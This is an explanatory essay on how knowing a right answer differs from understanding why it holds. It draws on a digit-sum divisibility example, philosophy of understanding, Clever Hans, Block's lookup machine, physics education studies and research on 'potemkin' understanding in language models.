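# Right Answers and Understanding: Explaining Why an Answer Holds and What Would Make It Wrong

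## Right answers, knowledge and understanding why

Understanding why something is so differs from knowing that it is so. A person can know that the sea rises twice a day without knowing what raises it. Philosophers have worried about this difference since Plato. Teachers worry about it because most tests record only whether an answer is right. The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because developers judge their systems largely by how many test questions they answer correctly. The difference matters in practice when circumstances change, because someone who does not know what an answer depends on gets no warning that it has stopped being correct.

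### One rule, three students

A whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3. For example, the digits of 471 add up to 12, so 471 is divisible by 3. Suppose three students take a test in which they must say whether each of fifty numbers below 200 is divisible by 3. Ada has memorised the answer for every number up to 200. Ben knows the rule and adds up the digits. Cara knows the rule and why it works. All three get every answer right.

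AI researchers would call the fifty questions a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that they use to score and compare systems. A student's accuracy is the share of the questions they get right, and everyone in the room has an accuracy of 100 per cent. Ada would fail on larger numbers, since she has no answer for 471. But no test of questions like these, however long, would distinguish Ben from Cara.

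What Cara knows is that 10 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, because 10 is 9 + 1. The same goes for 100, which is 99 + 1, and for every higher power of ten. The 4 in 471 stands for four hundreds, or 4 × 99 with 4 left over, and the 7 stands for seven tens, or 7 × 9 with 7 left over. So

471 = (4 × 99 + 7 × 9) + (4 + 7 + 1).

The part with the nines is a multiple of 3 whatever the digits are. Only the digit sum can decide the matter.

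Cara can use this to work out things nobody taught her. The rule must also hold for 9, since 9 divides 9, 99 and 999. It should fail for 7, because 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. It does fail for 14, which is a multiple of 7 but has digits that add up to 5. The rule also depends on writing numbers in base ten. In base 8 the columns stand for ones, eights and sixty-fours, and 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Twelve is written as 14 in base 8 (one eight and four ones), and its digits add up to 5, so the test for 3 gives the wrong answer.

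Borg (2000), in *Divisibility Magic*, proves the general result that the digit-sum test works in base *b* for a divisor *c* exactly when *c* divides *b* − 1. The test therefore works for 3 and 9 in base ten, 7 in base 8, and 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 in base 13. The proof also gives a counterexample for any *c* that is smaller than the base and does not divide *b* − 1. The number written as 1 followed by the digit *c* − 1 has digits that add up to *c*, but it equals *c* + (*b* − 1), which is not a multiple of *c*. For 7 in base ten, this number is 16.

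Blaise Pascal had seen most of this by the 1650s. In a passage translated in *M. Pascal's division machine* (Sakarovitch, 2009), he remarks that counting in tens is a convention, not a natural necessity, and promises a method for any divisor in any base. McDowell sets out the method in *Divisibility Tests*. To test for 7, we multiply each digit by the remainder that its place value leaves on division by 7, then add the results. The remainders for 1, 10 and 100 are 1, 3 and 2. For 168 the sum is 2 × 1 + 3 × 6 + 1 × 8 = 28, a multiple of 7, so 168 is one too. For 3 and 9 every remainder is 1, so the weighted sum is just the sum of the digits, as in the rule taught at school. Anyone who understands why the rule works for 3 is therefore close to a test for every other number.

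Ben is nowhere near it. If asked whether the rule works for 9 or for 7, he can try some numbers or guess by analogy with 3. The analogy would lead him to the right answer for 9 and the wrong one for 7, and he doesn't know enough to tell which guess is right.

Cara can do three things that Ben cannot. She can give an explanation, which says what a fact depends on, in this case the remainder that 10 leaves. She can answer what-if questions, which ask how a fact would change if a condition it depends on were different. Her reply that the test for 3 would fail if people counted in eights is a counterfactual, a claim about what would be true if something were different. Outside mathematics, such claims usually rest on some model of what causes what. She can also name failure conditions, the circumstances in which an answer, or the method behind it, would be wrong.

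In Cara these abilities have one source, but a student can have one without the others. Ben could memorize the explanation, recite it to an examiner, and still not know what to do in base 8. He could also find by trial that 7 does not work and remember that without knowing why. Since a student can fake any of the three, one question at a time, it remains open how well they distinguish understanding from fluent answering.

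### Knowing that and understanding why

Plato's *Meno* contains the oldest well-known version of the puzzle. Socrates imagines a man who has never been to the town of Larissa but has a correct opinion about which road leads there. That man will guide travellers just as well as someone who knows the way, so Meno wonders why anyone should prize knowledge above right opinion. Socrates answers with the legend that the sculptor Daedalus's statues ran away unless their owner tied them down. He says that true opinions are likewise good while they stay, but they slip out of the mind until one "makes them fast with causal reasoning" (W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation).

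On this view, a reason keeps you from losing the right answer later, but it adds nothing to the answer you give today. A year after the test, Ben may half remember a rule about adding up digits but not whether it was for 3 or for 7. He has no way to check his memory, whereas Cara can work out the rule again in a minute. Socrates still concedes that a right opinion, as long as it lasts, is no worse a guide to action than knowledge.

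Aristotle tied knowing more tightly to causes. He and Plato both sought *episteme*, which translators usually render as "knowledge". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports a decades-old argument that "understanding" is the better translation. It quotes the philosopher Jonathan Lear, who reads Aristotle as requiring a person with *episteme* to grasp the cause or explanation of a thing as well as the thing itself. Aristotle seems to have wanted a deduction from first principles, whereas people today will say they understand why the coffee spilled if they know somebody knocked the table. Cara's proof would come closer to satisfying Aristotle than most everyday explanations do.

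Later philosophers turned to "knowing that", and asked what it takes to know a single proposition, such as "I have two hands". Nobody is sure why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that ancient scepticism may have prompted the change by putting even the plainest beliefs in doubt, or that the religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries may have made it urgent to sort good claims to knowledge from bad ones. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, adds the possibility that analysing knowledge proved so hard that the specialists got stuck on it.

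Philosophers took up understanding again towards the end of the twentieth century. Catherine Elgin argued that much of the best work in science and art aims more at understanding than at knowledge. Linda Zagzebski thought a theory of intellectual virtue was lopsided if knowledge was the only good it considered. Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that understanding is worth more than its parts, such as truth and justification, but that knowledge is not worth more than its own. They and their critics still disagree about what understanding is, including whether it is a kind of knowledge.

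The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes understanding why something is the case from understanding a whole subject, such as politics. Ben and Cara differ over the first kind, which means grasping the reason a fact holds rather than knowing only that it holds.

Mathematics teachers had independently drawn much the same distinction. Skemp (1976), in *Relational and Instrumental Understanding*, credits Stieg Mellin-Olsen of Bergen University with noticing that people use the word "understanding" in two senses. Relational understanding is "knowing both what to do and why". Instrumental understanding, which Skemp had until recently not counted as understanding at all, is "rules without reasons". Ben has instrumental understanding. Grimm cites the philosopher Philip Kitcher's observation that students can do well on the rote part of a science test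 without doing well on the part that asks them to apply a law to particular cases. The Larissa example has no such second part, since the only question is which way to walk.

### Right answers with nothing behind them

The most famous case of right answers without understanding is that of a horse named Hans. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten of Berlin, spent four years giving him something like an elementary school education. By 1904 Hans was tapping out sums, dates, spellings and musical notes with a hoof. That September a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, watched closely and correctly declared that von Osten was not using tricks.

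*Clever Hans* describes the experiments that solved the case. Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When Hans had to tap out a number printed on a card, 98 per cent of his answers were right if the questioner had seen the card and 8 per cent if nobody had. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated them knowing the totals. Tests with large blinders showed that Hans also needed to see the questioner. He got 89 per cent of answers right with the questioner in view and 6 per cent without.

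After asking a question, people leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, which was his signal to stop. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times.

Hans had found a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on a test but is not what the testers meant to measure. The case also shows the difference between performance, what a system does on a test, and competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. Hans's performance in arithmetic was excellent as long as he could see someone who knew the answer, but he had no competence in it.

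More right answers of the same kind would not have exposed that Hans was reading small head movements, and the September observers had already seen plenty. It came to light because somebody thought of a change that should not affect a horse that can count but would make one that cannot count fail. The case does not show that Hans was dull, and Stumpf called his precision in reading such small movements "astounding in the highest degree". But Stumpf went too far in taking the failure of so patient a teacher as support for the old view that horses and lower animals cannot think in concepts. Hans got bread and carrots for right answers and could produce them by watching heads, so he never had any reason to learn arithmetic.

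Even a clever experiment on a machine's answers can't always reveal that it is using a shortcut. The philosopher Ned Block describes such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to challenge the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. That view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block points out that only finitely many conversations can fit into an hour of typing. In his thought experiment, a huge team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies make sense, and stores the list in a machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences,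 and so on for the hour. Every reply is sensible, but Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit it displays belongs to the programmers.

The machine is like Ada on a vastly larger scale. If the judge asked why the digit-sum rule works, whether it would work in base 8 and where it breaks down, the machine would print replies as good as Cara's, because somebody had written them into it beforehand.

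The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Block supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour-long conversation uses a hundred of them, which makes 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also denies that his argument rules out intelligence in every programmed machine, since one with general means of learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own. Someone might defend the original view by adding that the machine must avoid a search through a rapidly growing number of possibilities. Block replies that this concedes his point, because the definition now depends on what happens inside the machine.

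The argument shows that right answers, even to every question anyone could ask in the time, do not logically guarantee understanding. It gives much less reason to doubt any actual system, and the arithmetic arguably counts against such doubt. Nothing physical could store 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, so a system that copes with a wide range of unforeseen questions must be using something more compact than a list of stored answers. Ben's rule is more compact than Ada's list, and Cara's reason covers more cases than any stock of separate rules. A compact method doesn't prove understanding, though, since Hans's was very compact and worked for every subject on the timetable. Block suspects that a modest store of conversations plus a bag of tricks might do as well in a Turing test as most people would.

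A large language model, an AI system that developers train to predict text, is harder to classify than the horse or the lookup machine. It cannot have stored an answer to everything people ask it, but the text it learns from is full of questions with answers and explanations, very likely including the digit-sum rule and its proof. When a language model says correctly that 471 is divisible by 3, the answer may come from a remembered passage, a pattern that happens to fit, or a process that serves the same function as Cara's reasoning. The reader sees the same words in each case. Many recent systems are reasoning models, which are language models that developers have trained to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For 471, the chain of thought might add up the digits and mention that 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. This gives an examiner more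 evidence than a bare "yes", but a model can pick up the wording of a proof just as Ben can, and the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

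## What grasping an explanation adds to a right answer

A house burns down, and a fire officer tells the owner's child that faulty wiring was the cause. The officer is right, and the child has good reason to believe what the officer says. The child can now correctly say why the house burned down, but has no idea how the wiring led to the fire. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard used this case in *Knowing the answer, understanding and epistemic value* (2008) to argue that a person can know why something happened without understanding why.

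On the usual analysis, you know why something is so if you know that it is so because of a particular reason. It is hard to require more than this for knowing why. Lawler remarks in *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements* that it would be odd to say that Maria knows her grandfather died because he had stomach cancer but doesn't know why he died. A child who knows that a house burned down because of its wiring may still lack an answer to what Bradford Skow calls a vertical follow-up question. If someone says that Suzy threw a rock because Billy keeps ignoring her, we can still ask what being ignored has to do with throwing rocks. An adult could answer the same kind of question about the house by saying that the wiring gave off sparks, which set the wooden walls alight.

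Ben is in the child's position. He knows that 471 is divisible by 3 because its digits add up to 12. That reason is true as far as it goes, but he cannot say what adding up digits has to do with dividing by 3.

### Six abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills thinks that people in such cases lack a set of abilities. Her example is the claim that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy. Someone could accept this on another person's word and have only a dim sense of how the reason connects to the conclusion. To understand why giving is right, they need what Hills calls cognitive control, the ability to work with that connection and draw inferences from it.

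Hills lists six abilities that make up this control. For example, the digit-sum test works for 3 because 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Someone who understands why the test works can do the following.

1. Follow another person's explanation. Cara can read a teacher's working for 471 and see why the part with the nines drops out.
2. Explain the fact in their own words. Cara might say that swapping a ten for a one throws away a nine, and throwing away nines never affects whether 3 divides what is left.
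3. Infer the fact from the reason. If Cara had never heard of the test, the remark that 10 leaves a remainder of 1 would be enough for her to work it out.
4. Infer a similar fact from a similar reason. On hearing that 100 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, Cara can conclude that cutting a number into pairs of digits and adding the pairs will test for 11. For 1,353 the sum is 13 + 53 = 66, a multiple of 11, and 1,353 is indeed 11 × 123.
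5. Give the reason when presented with the fact. If someone asks Cara why the test works for 3, she mentions the remainder.
6. Give the reason for a similar fact. If someone points out that only the last digit matters for divisibility by 5, Cara can say that 10 leaves no remainder, so the other columns make no difference.

People can have more or less of this control. Ben could appear to have some of the listed abilities by reciting a memorised explanation. The abilities that involve similar facts are harder to fake, as long as the examiner picks facts Ben hasn't met. Hills recommends what-if questions to test whether someone understands why the climate is warming.

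Other philosophers have reached similar views by thinking about what a person grasps. Stephen Grimm compares it to a map of causes in which each point can take different values. He argues that a person who grasps the map can anticipate how a change at one point will or won't affect the others, which takes more than agreeing that the map is correct. This ability lets a good mechanic make sense of an engine she has never seen before.

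### Is understanding just knowledge?

Kareem Khalifa thinks that all this makes understanding sound more exotic than it is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, to understand why something is so is to know a correct explanation of it, so once we have theories of explanation and knowledge, we don't need a separate theory of understanding. Khalifa accepts that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial". Scientists who test rival explanations and drop the ones that fail use the same abilities as when they find out anything else.

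Emily Sullivan adds that even knowing a simple fact involves abilities. For example, I know that a traffic light is red only if I would have noticed had it been green. If such knowledge already requires some sensitivity to how things might have been, that sensitivity cannot distinguish understanding from knowledge.

Paulina Sliwa uses Pritchard's own example against him. Suppose the child has no idea what faulty wiring is and can't rule out that it's a kind of lightning strike. Then the child doesn't know that faulty wiring burned the house down, only that something the grown-ups call "faulty wiring" did. Sliwa says that if we add enough to the example for the child to know the cause, we also give the child a little understanding.

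Grimm similarly argues that to believe the house burned down because of the wiring, and not merely repeat the words, the child must see that with sound wiring the house would, other things being equal, still be standing. He accepts the old view that understanding is knowledge of causes, but he thinks this knowledge includes a grasp of how one thing depends on another. This brings him close to Hills's view of what understanding requires.

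Lawler replies that Pritchard never meant the child to be so ignorant. The child may know roughly what faulty wiring is and guess that sound wiring would have saved the house, but still be unable to say how this fault led to this fire. A true "because" also doesn't always mean that the effect wouldn't have happened without the cause. If Anne shoots Carl dead, and Bob would have shot him if she hadn't, Carl died because Anne shot him, even though he would have died anyway.

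The financial crisis of 2007–2008, another of Lawler's examples, shows where the two sides disagree. Many people know that it happened partly because a housing bubble burst in the United States, but cannot say what would have happened if the bubble had been smaller. Hills would say that these people do not understand why the crisis happened, while Sliwa would say that they understand it a little, because they know a cause. Lawler would credit them with "shallow" knowledge of why it happened, and would reserve understanding for people who can explain how the bursting of the bubble led to the crisis.

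Part of the disagreement is about how much someone must know to understand why something happened. Skow sets a high standard and denies that someone understands why litmus paper turned red if they know only that it was in acid. Grimm objects that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding, since people think they understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, but few could describe the mechanism.

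Another example, from Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm, comes closer to showing a real difference. An experienced fire investigator has an apprentice who believes everything she says. She explains how heat spreads and what each mark at the scene indicates, and she answers every question. At some point she can only say, "Can't you see that this is what's going to happen?" The apprentice can't, and can't make sense of the next complicated fire.

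For Hills, the apprentice has the facts but lacks the ability. A defender of the knowledge view must say that the apprentice is still missing some knowledge, perhaps because he has taken in some of the investigator's sentences without really grasping them. This is a fair reply, but it makes the missing knowledge hard to tell apart from an ability, because the apprentice could also merely repeat a further sentence saying that these conditions lead to that result.

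The two sides agree that someone can memorise an accurate explanation without understanding it. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (Khalifa, Islam and colleagues, 2022) reports that virtually all philosophers accept this. An examiner therefore doesn't need to settle the dispute before deciding what to ask. On either view, hearing Ben recite the proof is not enough to show that he understands it, and it makes sense to give him a case he hasn't seen.

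### Luck

Jonathan Kvanvig argues that luck can spoil knowledge without spoiling understanding. If he is right, understanding is not a kind of knowledge. He imagines someone reading a history of the Comanche that is full of errors, but the reader's dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. Kvanvig thinks the reader can come to understand the subject as long as the resulting beliefs are true, cohere and fit the reader's evidence, even if the reader arrived at them by luck.

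Pritchard thinks that whether luck rules out understanding depends on the kind of luck. If a gust of wind blows a bad shot onto the target, the archer deserves no credit for hitting it. The Comanche reader's luck is like this, and Pritchard thinks it rules out understanding as well as knowledge. In other cases the person does everything right but could easily have gone wrong, like a traveller who looks at the one real barn in a district full of convincing fakes. *Reassessing lucky understanding* adapts one of Pritchard's cases of this sort. Nero comes home to find his house in flames, and a firefighter correctly tells him that a faulty breaker box is to blame. Nero doesn't realise that most of the people nearby dressed as firefighters are on their way to a costume party and would have told him something false. Pritchard holds that someone in Nero's position does not know why the house is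 burning but can understand why. Experiments on what ordinary people say about such cases have given mixed support to this view.

Whether luck matters seems to depend on how much a person can check. Suppose Cara's textbook was full of misprints that happened to cancel out and leave a valid proof. She would still understand the rule as well as anyone, because she can go through each step herself. Kvanvig's reader can't check a history of the Comanche this way. A false history could be just as coherent, and nothing in the reader's grasp of it would reveal the error. Kvanvig's view is therefore much easier to accept for proofs than for history.

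### Telling someone why

If you tell me that the next train arrives at 4:15, I know it too. Myles Burnyeat argued in 1980 that understanding does not pass from person to person like this. A teacher can explain clearly how type 2 diabetes works, and some students may still not understand it. Linda Zagzebski explains this by saying that nobody else can understand something for you. Hills says understanding is an ability, which people usually can't acquire just by hearing about it. She uses this to explain why it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong just because someone else says so. We want to understand the answers to moral questions, and taking another person's word for them does not give us that understanding.

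But telling sometimes works well. If I ask why you are late and you say "traffic", I understand at once. Kenneth Boyd points out that nobody else can do my believing for me either, but I can still learn facts from other people. Lawler argues that we can also learn from others how a cause led to its effect. The fire officer could have told the child about the sparks and the wooden walls.

Grimm answers that the listener must already have the right concepts. "Traffic" is enough explanation because any adult knows how traffic affects journeys, and could say what would have happened if you had left earlier or taken the train. Similarly, "ten is nine and one" may be enough for a pupil who is good at remainders, but it will mean nothing to one who hasn't learned about them. So a listener can get the missing piece by being told it, but only if they can already use it. This is compatible with Hills's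 view, although it makes understanding easier to pass on than Burnyeat suggests.

Pritchard thinks curiosity shows the difference between knowing a cause and understanding. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides will normally keep asking questions until she sees how it causes them. He concludes that inquiry aims at understanding. In *Understanding and veritism*, Pritchard (2024) argues that this is consistent with truth being the most basic good in inquiry. He has also claimed that understanding is always an achievement, which takes either real skill or overcoming an obstacle. This claim is less convincing. J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon observe that someone can understand why a tumble-dryer isn't working simply by noticing that it is unplugged.

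### Putting it into words

Philosophers often cite the chicken-sexer, who can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. Many would say the chicken-sexer knows which are which. Zagzebski thinks understanding is different, because it includes being able to give reasons. It would be strange to say someone understands the American Civil War but cannot explain anything about it.

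Grimm disagrees and thinks that people can understand things they cannot put into words. Peter Lipton likewise argued that understanding is possible without explanation. A person might learn how a device works by handling it, and so grasp what depends on what before having any description of it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, give the example of a chess grandmaster whose feel for a position shows in the moves but may be hard to put into words.

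The chicken-sexer is a poor example of wordless understanding, since he knows that a chick is male but nobody claims he understands why. A better example is a mechanic who can predict what will happen if she loosens any part of an engine but gets muddled when she tries to explain it. She falls short on Hills's list because she cannot explain things in her own words, but it seems harsh to conclude that she does not understand the engine. Ben, by contrast, can learn to say the right words and still be unable to predict anything. An examiner who only asks for explanations will underestimate the mechanic's understanding and overestimate Ben's.

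The feeling of understanding is a worse guide than either. Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the modern study of scientific explanation, was wary of the notion of understanding for this reason. He wrote in 1966 that an answer can relieve someone's puzzlement and still be "not adequate for the purposes of science", which needs claims that it can test. Conspiracy theories give their believers a strong sense that everything makes sense, while a correct explanation may not produce that feeling at all. Henk de Regt later concluded that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Ben may well feel that he understands divisibility by 3, since his rule has always worked. Psychologists have found that people often overestimate how well they understand everyday machines.

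But Hempel's warning applies to the feeling of understanding, not to understanding itself. Michael Friedman pointed out in 1974 that knowledge also has a psychological side, since knowing something requires believing it, yet few people conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. He then proposed an objective measure of understanding.

### Saying more with less

Friedman argued that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of separate facts we have to accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher developed this idea in terms of patterns of argument, so that a theory unifies a subject when it lets us derive many conclusions by reusing a few patterns. In school arithmetic, for example, pupils learn to test for divisibility by 2 or 5 using the last digit, by 4 using the last two digits, and by 3 or 9 using the sum of the digits. Ben knows these as separate rules, while Cara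 can derive them all from the remainders that the place values leave on division.

Daniel Wilkenfeld restated the idea in 2018 in terms of compression, the storing of information in less space. Some students memorise a logical derivation of twenty or thirty steps, but Wilkenfeld can rebuild it from a few basic facts and rules of thumb. In his view, understanding is having such a small core and being able to generate the rest from it.

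Computer scientists measure compression by description length. Let *L(D)* be the number of bits needed to write down some data *D* as they stand. With a model *M*, such as a rule or a law, we write down the model once and then only whatever it leaves open. The model compresses the data if

*L(M)* + *L(D | M)* < *L(D)*,

where *L(D | M)* is the length of what remains to be written once we have the model. An outcome to which the model gives probability *P* costs −log<sub>2</sub> *P* bits. One that the model puts at 1 in 2 costs one bit, one at 1 in 8 costs three, and a certainty costs nothing. Good predictions therefore make for short descriptions.

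Queloz and Beckmann illustrate this with hourly weather reports. Sending "rain" or "dry" every hour takes 24 bits a day. Suppose we discover that a cold front always brings six hours of rain. If exactly one front passes each day and its rain always falls within that day, the rain can start at only 19 different hours, and five bits are enough to identify the hour. We must also send the rule once, and any exceptions take extra bits.

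Queloz and Beckmann reject the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's claim that understanding is simply compression. They compare two ways to shorten the records of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Johannes Kepler found patterns in how the planets move, which let him reduce two decades of Brahe's observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by inventing shorthand for recurring terms, but the shorthand would capture only patterns in how Brahe wrote, so no one could use it to predict where Venus will be next month.

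Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding a subject means having a mental model that captures how its parts are related. Such a model allows prediction, and prediction allows compression, which they call the "shadow" of understanding. We can't tell what someone has understood from the amount of compression, and the most economical system is not always the most illuminating. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" using a single symbol, ↑, which means "not both". But this smaller vocabulary makes everyday reasoning harder to follow, since "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). We still learn something about logic itself from the discovery that one symbol is enough, so its value depends on what we are trying to understand.

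The three students show why the range of the data matters too. Ben's rule replaces Ada's whole list, and on questions about divisibility by 3, adding Cara's explanation only makes the description longer. Her explanation shortens the description only when the data include other divisors and other bases. Isaac Newton's laws have a similar advantage over Kepler's, since they also cover moons, comets, tides and falling objects on Earth.

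### Why people look for understanding

Queloz and Beckmann also ask why we have a concept of understanding. Their proxy hypothesis is that it helps us find people with robust competence, who will succeed in unfamiliar conditions as well as routine ones. We need to know which doctor to trust and which teacher to learn from, but we see little of their work, and mostly in easy cases. Asking for an explanation, posing a what-if question or setting a hard problem is quicker than waiting to see more. We can also look at mistakes, because someone with a model of the subject tends to go wrong in a pattern that reflects the model's limits, while someone without one goes wrong erratically.

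They think this explains why human understanding is so compact. Experts have to show others that they deserve trust, and teachers have to get ideas across in limited time, so both benefit from having a few principles they can state. A system rewarded only for accurate prediction doesn't need such principles, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to end up with "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to follow. They put many deep learning systems and large climate models in this category.

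The proxy is less reliable for AI than for people. Queloz and Beckmann say that the signs of understanding work because they are hard, "at least for human agents", to show consistently without having the model. A person who explains a subject well has usually had to understand it first. A language model may only have picked up the wording, and developers train it to give answers that people like. Its fluent explanation of the digit-sum rule is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the same words from a pupil who had never read the proof. Patterns of error and performance on unfamiliar problems should be more informative, as long as the problems really are new to the system.

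Ilya Sutskever, a leading designer of language models, is more optimistic. He argues that predicting the next word well enough requires understanding the reality that produced the text. To predict how a detective story ends, for instance, a system needs some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in it. Queloz and Beckmann reply that successful prediction alone is not enough to show which structure a system has picked up. A language model might have captured shallow regularities in its training text, the deeper structure of the language, or the workings of the things that the text describes, and which of these it captured could vary by subject.

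## Explaining a concept and being able to use it

Physics teachers have good reason to doubt that a student who explains an idea well can also use it, though we usually assume so. Their students learn laws that can be stated in one sentence but often contradict what everyday experience has taught them.

### Physics students

*The initial knowledge state of college physics students* (Halloun and Hestenes, 1985) describes a test of what beginners believe about force and motion. Over three years, more than 1,000 college students took versions of it. Early versions asked for written answers, and the most common mistakes became the wrong options in a final multiple-choice version, so each wrong option was something many students believed. In interviews, students stuck to their answers and could usually give reasons for them.

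Teaching did little to change these beliefs. At Arizona State University, four professors taught the same course from the same textbook. One stressed definitions and logical order, one prepared elaborate demonstrations and had won two teaching awards, one solved problem after problem, and one was new to the course and followed the book. Scores on the test rose by only about 14 per cent in all four classes. Even the students who earned an A, mostly by solving exam problems, averaged only about 75 per cent at the end. Halloun and Hestenes warn that a student who keeps the old beliefs may "dress up his misconceptions in scientific jargon" and seem to have learned something.

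Eric Mazur, who had taught physics at Harvard since 1984, came across this work in 1990 and at first expected his own students to do better, but they didn't. In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, he writes that after a couple of months all students can recite Newton's third law, that two bodies always push on each other equally hard, and most can use it in calculations. But many of them firmly believe that when a heavy truck hits a light car, the truck exerts the larger force. One of his students asked whether to answer the test according to the lectures or according to how they really thought about such things.

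Mazur then began pairing questions in his exams. In the spring of 1991, the first question of a midterm asked what happens to light bulbs and to the current from the battery when someone closes a switch. The last question gave numerical values for a circuit and asked for a current and a voltage. Students had to set up and solve two equations using Kirchhoff's laws, the standard rules for how currents divide and voltages add up. The average score was 49 per cent on the first question and 69 per cent on the last, as Wieman and Perkins report in *Transforming Physics Education* (2005), although most physicists would find the first question easier.

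Thirty-nine per cent of students did substantially worse on the switch question than on the calculation, and only 9 per cent did worse on the calculation. Some scored zero on the switch question and ten out of ten on the calculation. Closing the switch opens a second path for the current, which lowers the total resistance, so the battery supplies more current. Over 40 per cent of the class believed that the current from the battery stays the same and splits between the two paths.

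Solving more textbook problems doesn't seem to improve understanding much. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied students who estimated they had solved between 300 and 2,900 such problems, about 1,500 on average. The students handled the formulas well but still had many of the familiar difficulties with basic mechanics, and those who had solved more problems understood the concepts hardly any better.

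Learning the concepts may help students with the calculations. In 1991 Mazur replaced much of his lecturing with short conceptual questions, which students answered alone and then argued about with their neighbours. He gave that class his 1985 final exam, and their average score was markedly higher than the 1985 class's, although he had spent less time on worked problems. The two classes were six years apart and Mazur had changed several things at once, so the result is only suggestive.

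### Thinking you can explain

People also overestimate what they can explain. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study of this by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations for four of these, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

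People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. One reason may be that they confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker, and who wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. People who can use a device but not explain it are the reverse of Mazur's students. Easy access to answers may make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may count something as known if they could easily get it from a search engine or an AI.

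Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion, so the drop in ratings may not come only from finding a gap in one's grasp of a particular device. Trying to explain a zip from scratch is still more informative than reciting Newton's third law, because the law comes as a ready-made sentence, while most people have never heard anyone explain a zip and must work out the steps themselves. What a person's explanation reveals therefore depends on how much of it they had to work out. A language model that explains a well-known concept may, like the student with Newton's law, have had nothing to work out.

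### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When they asked it to fill in a missing word in a poem with this scheme, it chose one that did not rhyme. It then correctly answered that the word did not rhyme. They call such cases potemkins, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

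Their argument starts from the question of why short exams work for people. Let *X* be the set of all pieces of text that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

*f* : *X* → {0, 1},

which assigns 1 to the texts it treats as valid and 0 to the others. Exactly one interpretation, *f*<sub>0</sub>, is correct. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people might have, including the mistaken ones. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of questions for which the following holds:

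if *f* is in *H*, and *f*(*x*) = *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*<sub>0</sub>.

A person who gets all the keystone questions right must have understood the concept. A system has potemkin understanding if it gets them all right but its interpretation still differs from the correct one, *f*<sub>0</sub>. Any *x* on which the two interpretations differ is a potemkin.

Suppose, for example, that the only mistake people made about divisibility by 3 was to think that a number had to end in 3, 6 or 9. We could then test them by asking only whether 13 is divisible by 3, because anyone who says no must have the right idea. A machine that stores Ada's list of answers up to 200 and says no to every larger number gets 13 right but 471 wrong, so 471 is a potemkin.

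Exams for people can be short because people's misunderstandings are few and predictable. Halloun and Hestenes relied on this when they used common mistakes as answer options. Such an exam also works for machines if they can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people do. Otherwise, a machine may pass the exam and still make mistakes that no examiner thought to check for.

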